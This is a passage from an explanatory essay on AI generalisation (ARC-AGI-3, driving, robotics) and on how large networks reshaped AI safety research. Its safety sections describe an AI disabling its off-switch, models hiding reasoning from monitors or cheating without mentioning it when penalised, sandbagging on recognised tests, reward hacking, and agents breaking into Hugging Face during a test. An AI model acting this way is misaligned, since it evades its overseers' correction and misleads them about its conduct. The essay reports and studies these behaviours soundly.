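On the Standard harness, scores rose steeply as reasoning increased from the low setting, though the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Keeping earlier work available apparently helped more than thinking longer about each move. The same was true of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% when the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported 38.3% with the reasoning retained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

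Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Neither of Astra's harnesses contains advice about particular games. Such advice can greatly raise a model's score without making the model more general. In a test with Duke University, a hand-written harness helped Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

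Astra succeeded by building a compact description of each game. Its notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it invented, including plans such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2". In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. This is a new form of program search, in which Astra writes its own library of operations for each game instead of using one written by people, as in 2020.

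Astra also learned from little experience. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even after they learned to finish the games.

This is the best evidence so far that a large pretrained network can handle tasks that were not in its training data. It is much stronger evidence than CLIP's scores on drawings, because the designers made the games different from one another and from existing games. But nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that Astra trained on many similar games, as earlier models may have trained on similar puzzles. A controlled experiment like the one with photographs and renditions would need a version of Astra trained without any such games.

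The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a player can find out whether an idea works by trying it. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that reasoning models automate a field well only if pretraining covers the necessary knowledge and the answers can be checked exactly. Astra's result is compatible with this, since the games require very little knowledge and give clear feedback. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the result was impressive but nobody yet knows how robust the model's symbolic descriptions are. He expects more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn any skill a person can.

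### Driving

A car may meet a hazard only once, without the chance a game player has to undo a bad move. Driving also involves many kinds of rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, trained transformers on about 500,000 hours of driving to forecast how other road users will move and plan the car's own path at the same time. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that performance improved as a power law in training compute, as it does for language models. Models with a lower training loss also generally did better on measures of driving.

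The best use of extra compute differed from Chinchilla's equal split. Model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. If compute is proportional to size times data, then

size ∝ C^0.6 and data ∝ C^0.4

where C is the amount of compute. Ten times more compute should therefore go into a model about 4 times larger, trained on about 2.5 times more driving.

A lower average loss doesn't guarantee better handling of rare events. If a hazard occurs on average once in a million hours of driving, there is a 61% chance that 500,000 hours contain no example of it. With ten times as much driving, that chance falls below 1%, but a developer who kept to Waymo's ratio would use over 300 times as much compute. Collecting rare events deliberately or simulating them may be cheaper. The Waymo researchers also briefly studied learning from the recorded movements of other vehicles, which would provide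 more examples from the same hours on the road.

A modular system offers another way to deal with rare events. One part detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path, so engineers can test and repair each part separately. They can also add a rule such as "never enter a level crossing unless there is room to leave it", which applies even if the training data contain no such case. An end-to-end network learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. It avoids losing information between modules, but engineers can't inspect its parts in the same way. Waymo's scaling results cover one family of learned models, so they can't show which approach is safer.

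Accident records are more direct evidence, but the worst accidents are too rare for quick conclusions. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous, the probability of no fatal crash in n miles would be

e^(−n/100,000,000)

A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without one before its record alone was good evidence that it was safer. Minor crashes are more common, so researchers can compare their rates much sooner. A good record in one city may also be weak evidence of how safe the fleet would be in another with snow or different road customs.

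Such a record measures the network together with the people who help when it cannot generalise. According to the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, Waymo relies on people who guide its taxis remotely in unfamiliar circumstances.

### The data gap in robot manipulation

Robots that handle objects have far less data to learn from than cars or chatbots. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video combined with the motor commands that produced each movement, which the web doesn't contain. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of such data. People usually create this data by repeatedly steering a robot through a task, such as folding a towel.

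Goldberg considers simulation and YouTube videos inadequate for teaching robots to manipulate objects. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but picking things up depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover the exact 3D movements of fingers and objects from flat video.

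Goldberg therefore recommends starting with conventional engineering. Geometry, physics and well-understood control algorithms can make a robot reliable enough for paid work on a narrow task. The robot then records data as it works, and developers use the data to improve it and to teach it related tasks. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has used this method to sort over 100 million packages, collecting 22 years of robot data in four years. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help them when they do. Goldberg has also heard that Waymo combines learning with conventional engineering.

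Like Sutton, he expects general learned methods to win eventually, but he disagrees about how long this will take. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA are more optimistic. According to The Robot Report, they believe an approach like the one behind chatbots will produce humanoid robots for surgery, factory work and housework within a few years. Roboticists disagree about whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

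The figure of 100,000 years is a weak basis for predicting a date, because data collection need not stay at about one year of data per year, and robots may not need as much data as chatbots. If 10,000 robots worked around the clock, they would collect that much data in ten years. A robot model can also start from a network pretrained on pictures and text, and the experiments with CLIP suggest that this can greatly reduce the number of new examples needed. Pretraining may help less with grip and friction, because pictures and text contain little information about them.

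The same experiments suggest that the variety of the training data matters more than the number of hours. Ambi's packages differ in shape and weight, but the machines and the task hardly change. A robot may therefore learn less about an unfamiliar kitchen from twenty-two years of sorting data than from a few months of data spread over a thousand homes. This is a problem for both Goldberg's plan and his opponents, because the narrow tasks that engineering makes reliable also produce the least varied data.

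A good test would put robots in homes that were not in their training data and count how often they finish ordinary jobs, such as clearing a table. The layouts and objects would also have to be unfamiliar, since a new kitchen might have a model of dishwasher that was in the training data. The testers would have to report every time a person helped a robot. Testing conventionally engineered robots in the same homes would show which kind of robot better handles conditions its developers did not plan for.

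## How has the dominance of large networks changed safety research?

AI safety research tries to stop AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Its methods depend on what those systems are like, and the most capable ones are now nearly all large neural networks. Developers train a network's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may do something its developers never considered.

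### How concentrated is AI research?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI preprints up to August 2020. A program sorted the words of the abstracts into several hundred topics. One of their measures of diversity has the form

D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the research, dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. If a field consists of two unrelated topics of equal size, with d = 1, then D is 0.5. If one of them grows to 90% of the field, D falls to 0.18.

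The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, so the early success of deep networks did not immediately narrow the field. Diversity stopped rising around 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies did more research on topics such as advertising, recommendations and graphics processors, while universities did more on medicine and law. But when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations, the difference between companies and others was often too small to distinguish from chance, and MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were among the organisations with the least diverse research.

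That study ended before ChatGPT appeared. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) followed AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, when their yearly number rose from 12,520 to 44,832. Among papers whose authors' affiliations they could identify, the share written only by academics rose from 62% to 65%, and the share written only by company researchers stayed near 9%. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports that companies led at first in papers on language models, but that universities such as Tsinghua had overtaken them by 2024.

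Companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that universities' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Universities still write most of the papers, but when they study the most capable systems, they usually study ones that companies built.

### What do safety researchers study?

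*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers collected by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted images, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction or rewrites its own code. The papers studied random forests (collections of decision trees) and support vector machines (a kind of kernel method) as well as neural networks. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

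Arb Research publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety. The table groups the 74 research agendas in its review of 2025 and shows how many need a large trained network, usually a language model. An agenda counts if it works on a network's training data, prompts, outputs or weights.

| Area | Agendas | Need a large trained network | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling behaviour | 25 | 21 | 222 |
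| Interpretability | 14 | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 12 | 183 |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Theory | 9 | 1 | 65 |
| Several agents, or AI and society | 6 | 0 | 62 |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 74 | 53 (72%) | 772 |

The count involves some judgement. For instance, one agenda has two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Any system that can argue could in principle be used, but in practice researchers use language models. Some papers also appear under more than one agenda.

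The two reviews also differ in what they covered, so the contrast between them overstates the change. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on language models first appears. Arb Research searched both but included only work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended effects, so it would rarely have included research on classifiers that tolerate wrong labels.

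### From ideal agents to prosaic alignment

Much of the earlier theory about advanced AI concerned an ideal agent, which chooses whichever action a has the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a)·U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is how much the agent values o. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 for finishing a job and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If disabling the switch doesn't reduce its utility, doing so raises the robot's expected utility from 0.9 to 1, so the robot disables it. Designing an agent that accepts being switched off or changed is the problem of corrigibility.

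The argument holds for any system that maximises expected utility, however it is built. That generality appeals to someone who doesn't know how future AI will work. But the argument doesn't show whether a particular trained network behaves like the ideal agent, or how to train a network that leaves the switch alone.

In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed that safety research concentrate on "prosaic" AI, which would match human abilities using known learning methods and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and argued that this was enough to justify the focus, though he did not claim it was the most likely future.

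Researchers could start safety research at once. They could already write a learning algorithm that might become very capable with enough computing power, but nobody could write a program that would make it pursue human values. Waiting to learn the details of future systems would help less than it seemed. If the most likely version of an unknown detail has probability p, researchers can assume that version and begin. Knowing the truth in advance would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p, which is fourfold when p = 25%.

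Another reason was that if powerful AI arrived soon, there would be less time for new theories of intelligence to emerge, so the AI would more likely be prosaic. Safety work would also be more valuable in that case, because fewer people would have had time to do any. Even if powerful AI needed a new idea, it would probably still use many of the same techniques as prosaic AI.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of ideal agents, thought that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that proving no solution exists is very hard, because the proof has to rule out every possible approach. He added that if the problem was insoluble, people needed strong evidence of that early, since they would then have to agree not to build such systems.

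Christiano's bet has held up, because today's leading systems are trained networks. He was mostly thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Current models first learn to predict text, which teaches them a great deal about people before any training with rewards begins.

Work on the older problems continues on a smaller scale. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of the same yearly review, matches agendas to problems from the earlier theory. It lists 29 agendas that could help with goals that generalise wrongly to new situations and 26 that bear on AI systems deceiving their supervisors, but only six that address corrigibility. This may be partly because researchers can study wrong generalisation and deception experimentally in existing models.

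### Testing, training and reading a network

If a hand-written program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but a network has no such line because its behavior comes from billions of weights set by training. Researchers can test what the network does, train it to do something else, or try to work out how it functions from its weights.

#### Evaluations

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its behaviour. Language models make this easy because they accept instructions in ordinary language, so a tester can pose as a customer or a hacker without building new software for each role.

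Testers can sample only a tiny part of what a general model might do. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit assumes that real requests resemble the tests, so it may not hold under distribution shift.

Safety testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A spam filter cannot recognise a test, but a large language model may be able to, and could then behave unusually well or hide an ability, which makes its results harder to trust. Arb Research lists separate research agendas for measuring this awareness and for detecting hidden abilities. Researchers also build scenarios meant to elicit deception, which critics call "artificial and contrived".

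#### Human feedback and its successors

The standard way to change a model's behaviour after pretraining is to use human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

Pr(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

For example, if answer a scores one point higher than answer b, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer a. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

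A modest number of comparisons can be enough because the pretrained network already has features for concepts such as politeness and danger, so training mainly has to change how the network uses them. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that the model has learned roughly human concepts and that noise in the ratings doesn't hide what people want. Raters' random mistakes would mostly cancel out, as they do in image labels. But if raters consistently prefer flattering answers, more ratings will teach the model to flatter more reliably.

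Newer methods replace some of the ratings with a written document that describes how the model should behave. Developers train the model to follow this document, often using another model to judge its responses. This requires models that can apply a general written principle to a new case, which small networks could not do.

Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive or harmful in many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The reuse of features, which helps a model generalize from a few good examples, may also let a few bad ones affect its behavior across many tasks.

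#### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal signals. One common technique, sparse coding, takes the vector x that a layer produces and approximates it as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is the same for all inputs, while its strength fᵢ varies and is zero for most inputs. Researchers hope that each direction matches a concept a person can name. If a direction is active whenever the model generates text about Paris, they can add or remove it and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

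This technique is useful only because large networks learn their own features. In a linear model with hand-designed features, the designers already know what each number means. The technique also assumes that the network stores concepts as directions that add together, and it requires access to the network's internal signals. Arb Research describes researchers working on one small agenda who expect such tools to stop working if future AI runs on something other than today's matrix arithmetic, such as brain-like hardware. These researchers want a theory of goals that applies to any kind of system.

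Other researchers assume that these methods may fail, and look for ways to get useful work safely from untrusted models.

### What happens if models stop reasoning in readable text?

Models that solve puzzles by writing out intermediate steps have given researchers another source of evidence. A person or a second model can read the steps and flag bad intentions, such as a plan to cheat on a test, before the model acts on them.

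Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why monitoring a model's written reasoning works and why they consider it fragile. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, so a network with 100 layers can do only about 100 steps in sequence before it writes something. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down partial results and read them back, using its text as working memory. The model may not need to do this on easy tasks, so a monitor could miss a simple bad plan.

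Even on hard tasks, the text may not stay readable. If training rewards only correct answers, nothing in it keeps the model's writing understandable to people. The writing may drift into a private shorthand, much as GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games did. A reader who knew the game could follow "extend 8 to 3", but a monitor might not be able to follow a long plan compressed in the same way.

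Training a model on the monitor's alarms can make matters worse. Suppose the training reward is

reward = task score − λ·(1 if the monitor raises an alarm, otherwise 0)

where λ is the size of the penalty. A model that cheats and writes about it pays the penalty. It can avoid the penalty by not cheating, but also by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating raises the task score, the second option earns more. The alarms then stop, and the developers may wrongly conclude that the model has become honest.

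A new design could remove the text altogether. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. If the model instead fed a vector of 10,000 numbers back into itself, at 16 bits each, it could pass on up to 160,000 bits per step. This might make reasoning faster or better, so developers have a reason to try it. But people can't read such vectors, so a monitor would need much more reliable interpretability tools than today's.

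To find out whether monitoring still works, testers need cases where they know the model misbehaved. They can tempt it to cheat and count how often a monitor flags the cheating. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 cases with access to the reasoning and 60 with access to only the actions, the reasoning clearly helps. If it catches 60 either way, the reasoning adds nothing.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen with GPT-6 Astra. A safety method that relies on readable reasoning can therefore weaken from one model to the next, although a fall in one model doesn't show which of these causes was responsible or that the trend will continue. Korbak and colleagues had recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. Developers who follow that advice could have to give up a faster design.

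### Who can do the research?

Researchers can study ideal agents with pen and paper, but to study a large network they need access to it. How much access they need depends on the method. Testing a model's behaviour usually requires only a paid account. Interpretability research requires the model's internal signals, which companies rarely share for their best models. To find out how pretraining affects safety, researchers have to pretrain models themselves.

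Few universities can afford to do this at the largest scale. They can rent chips, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be far too expensive for academics. At $2 per chip per hour, 5,000 chips would cost $7.2 million a month. Academics therefore often work with smaller, less capable models. Models with published weights help, because anyone with enough hardware can inspect and retrain them. In a neighbouring field, *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, 2026) found that only 21.2% of work in a leading conference's research track relied solely on commercial models.

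Some behaviours may appear only in the largest models, which makes safety research harder. A result from a small open model may not carry over to a commercial one, and outsiders often can't check whether it does. Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that research groups without industrial computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their systems.

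Many researchers have moved to the companies that build large models. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, most of them at the large AI companies, work on adjusting models' behaviour through training. Researchers at these companies have access to models that outsiders lack, but their employers influence what they study and publish. As an example, Klinger and colleagues cite Google's opposition to a paper on the risks of large language models, which ended with two of the company's leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, losing their jobs.

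Collaboration could give academics access without making them employees. To see how common it is, Maganur and Kejriwal compared the actual share of papers with both academic and company authors to the share expected if authors teamed up at random. If a is the share of academics among all authors and b the share of company researchers, a team of k people includes both with probability

1 − (1 − a)^k − (1 − b)^k + (1 − a − b)^k

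If teams formed at random from a pool of 80% academics and 20% company researchers, for instance, 67% of five-person teams would be mixed. The actual share was well below the expected share in every major subfield. This is only weak evidence of a barrier, because people in any field tend to write papers with colleagues from their own workplace. The measure would be more informative if researchers compared it with the same figure for a field that needs little computing power.

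### Can models do safety research themselves?

Large language models can also write code and run experiments, so some researchers want to use them to study the safety of other models. Anthropic published a study of such automated alignment researchers in August 2026. The approach should work best where a program can score the result.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is a good example. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, to imitate people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. They then calculate how much of the gap the strong model closes:

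share recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the three accuracies are 80%, 60% and 90%, the share is 20/30, or 67%. An automated researcher can try hundreds of training methods and keep those that raise this number. It may also find a method that exploits a flaw in the test, so people still have to check how it got the result.

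Other questions, such as whether a model is hiding a goal, have no such score because nobody has a list of correct answers. A model that is hiding a goal would also be unreliable for researching that question. Proposals such as debate try to make checking easier by having one model point out flaws in another's argument. They depend on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

Models may also be unreliable at routine parts of research. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes how the reviewers used language models in 2025 to filter and sort more than 3,000 links. The models systematically left out relevant work, so people had to go through the links again by hand. An attempt to reorganise the list of agendas with AI also gave poor results. Models have improved a lot since then, but the example shows why someone has to check for omissions as well as errors.

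If automated research works, computing power will matter even more. Universities can now compete with companies for researchers by offering them the freedom to choose their own questions. But when the researchers are copies of a model, a company with a hundred times as many chips as a university can run roughly a hundred times as many of them.

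## Should safety research concentrate on one kind of system?

Most technical safety research is now on large language models, and automated researchers built from these models may well keep the same focus. Whether this is wise depends on how likely the most dangerous future systems are to resemble today's, and on how much of the research would still be useful if they don't.

### The case for concentration

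People already rely on language models, which can cause harm by giving a patient dangerous advice or deleting a company's files. Preventing such harm takes research on language models, whatever method comes next.

Experiments on existing systems also expose mistakes quickly. A researcher with an idea for making models more honest can train a small model to test it within days, and drop it if it fails. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, notes that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with English sentences, such as an instruction to respond as a peaceful, ethical and wise person would. Nobody could have tested that method before language models existed. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts published by the research organisation FAR.AI,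 one of the most common criticisms of the field's past work was that it relied too much on theoretical argument.

There may also be little time to develop a rival method. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If such growth continues for a few years, language models could do most intellectual work before anyone gets a rival method working.

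Two of the interviewees thought researchers should concentrate on language models even if human-level AI is unlikely to come from them, because people should deal first with a danger they can see approaching, even if other dangers do more harm overall.

The case for concentrating safety research on one kind of system depends on how well the findings transfer to other kinds. We would learn little about a different kind of system from a thousand quick experiments on language models if the results depended on something only language models have.

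### What researchers expect

In interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, the FAR.AI interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, with human-level AI defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Seven interviewees expected something like improved versions of the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. The sample was not representative, and nobody from MIRI took part.

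The doubters had several reasons. Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough of its day. Adam Gleave thought that training text might run out, and wondered whether models trained on short tasks would learn to do long ones. Ryan Greenblatt suspected that models would need to reason in something other than language. But three of the four people who discussed the question expected human-level AI to be some kind of neural network.

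Models can now complete tasks that take people hours, but not yet projects that take months, which partly answers Gleave's question. If Greenblatt is right, future models may still be large networks but no longer reason in text that people can read.

A broader survey for the AAAI panel found more doubt. Of its 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were from companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel's researchers pointed to weak long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and the lack of a human-like memory for events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

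These answers predate the results of 2026, which partly support both sides. Scaling alone was not enough for the ARC puzzles, as the doubters would have expected, but the systems that did well on them were still built on pretrained networks. Someone who correctly predicted that scaling would not be enough could therefore still have been wrong to expect a different kind of system.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, rejects language models more firmly. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his long-standing objections is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

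(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.1%, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. But reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back, so the assumption that they never recover is false. Without recovery, completing the long tasks in METR's estimates would require an extremely small e.

LeCun also argues that text teaches a system too little about the physical world. In its chapter on robots, the AAAI panel similarly argues that an agent that only reads or watches cannot learn how to act. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because the pretrained model learned the games' rules by acting. The objection is more convincing for robots because robot data is scarce.

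### Did language models win because of the chips?

A method can also lead its field because it fits existing chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery".

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but they lacked suitable hardware. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did badly because they had to move data back and forth through a narrow channel to memory. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

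Hooker warns that the same thing could now happen to a rival of today's networks. For example, capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips used for deep learning. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so an idea that needs one may never get a fair test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models, suggesting that developers may keep improving transformers because these suit the chips, and neglect text diffusion models that might be better in the long run.

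*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too. If they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, they help create a market for those chips.

The achievements of language models in 2026 cannot refute Hooker's argument, because nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives. But her argument doesn't show that a better method exists. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, text diffusion models did about as well as ordinary language models once both were properly tuned. The experiments were small, so this is weak evidence against the idea that a better method has been overlooked.

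If specialised chips make rivals to language models harder to develop, AI research as a whole has a reason to explore more methods. Klinger and colleagues likewise suggest preserving a diversity of methods until people know more about the merits and dangers of each. But the same difficulty would probably keep language models dominant for longer, which strengthens the case for safety research on them.

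### Byrnes's brain-like systems

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the field is preparing for the wrong system. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he writes that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to come instead from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet. His main evidence is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system that allowed people to invent language and science without earlier text to imitate.

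Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's picture of the brain as two systems: a learning subsystem that acquires knowledge from experience, and a steering subsystem that guides what the first one learns and supplies rewards, such as pleasure from eating when hungry. An AI of this type would be more like MuZero, a program that learned games through planning and reward, than like a chatbot.

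*Foom & Doom 2* explains why such a system would need different safety work. Suppose Ahmed queues for ice cream. A network trained to predict text about people like Ahmed tends to generate the same behaviour in the same situation, including the good manners. A reward-driven system that observes Ahmed learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. If getting ice cream is its goal and it can safely push in, nothing it has observed gives it a reason not to.

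Byrnes illustrates how much language models owe to imitation with invented probabilities of a model producing a difficult proof.

| Stage of training | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining on text | 0.1% |
| After training on preferences | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 tenfold improvements, or 95% on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, and that many of these are decent because people usually behave decently. A brain-like system would not start with such behaviours. Its designers would have to write a reward function in code, and learning programs are good at finding loopholes in code, as when one avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

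A brain-like system would also be harder to test, because it would keep learning after its release, and an ability that was missing during a test could appear a month later. Byrnes also guesses that training one would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and governments could not control the technology by monitoring large data centres.

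The weakest part of Byrnes's argument is its premise that language models can never reach superintelligence, which he says he won't defend there. One reader replied that several quite different designs now match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests a shared limit rather than a missing trick. Another argued that, without language models, there is little reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time. A third answered that there is a reason to expect one, because many more people can experiment now that a training run using about as much computation as a human lifetime costs roughly $200,000.

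Byrnes has argued that reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards success by any means and so makes models more likely to lie and cheat. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code, a programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the website Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. This fits Byrnes's warning, but one incident can't show how often reinforcement learning has this effect.

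His argument matters even to people who reject the premise, because as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, language models may come to resemble the systems he describes. He answers the objection that nobody can study a future method by pointing out that the brain can be studied now. He studies how human social instincts produce kindness, hoping that engineers could write a reward function with a similar effect.

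### Guaranteed safe AI

Another response to uncertainty about future methods is to make safety depend less on how the system works inside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

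Suppose a hospital's delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and detects people 3 metres away. The specification requires it to stop before anyone touches it. In the world model, people move at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. The robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and a person covers at most 1.5 metres in that second. Since 1 + 1.5 is less than 3, the robot will always stop in time if it brakes as soon as it detects someone. The proof holds whatever kind of network chooses the route, but it doesn't cover a child running at 4 metres per second, because that is faster than anyone in the world model can move.

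Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4%.

Their approach already works in narrow settings. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and can prove limits on the risk of collision for some robots. Writing a specification that stops a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on who asks, what they already know and what they do next. A complete specification would have to cover too many cases, which is also why hand-written rules failed at recognising objects. Engineers could instead write the specification in logic and use neural networks to recognise concepts such as "injured person", but the guarantee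 would then depend on those networks, which can fail when inputs differ from their training data.

Critics say the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can also represent people as a set of possible behaviours, as the robot example does, instead of predicting what each person will do. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality. Even a flawless proof can therefore give a weak guarantee. For 1,000 steps, the minimum probability is 90% if ε is 0.01% but only 37% if ε is 0.1%.

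They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to seize power would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is less convincing, because a network can predict well without containing a model that people can check. Learned weather models, for instance, forecast well, but nobody can read the laws of physics from their weights. Finally, they reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that their method at least makes its assumptions explicit.

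Progress in AI may help with the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues expected learning systems to make theorem proving easier. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But such proofs don't establish that a world model is accurate or that a specification captures what people mean by harm.

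### Scientist AI

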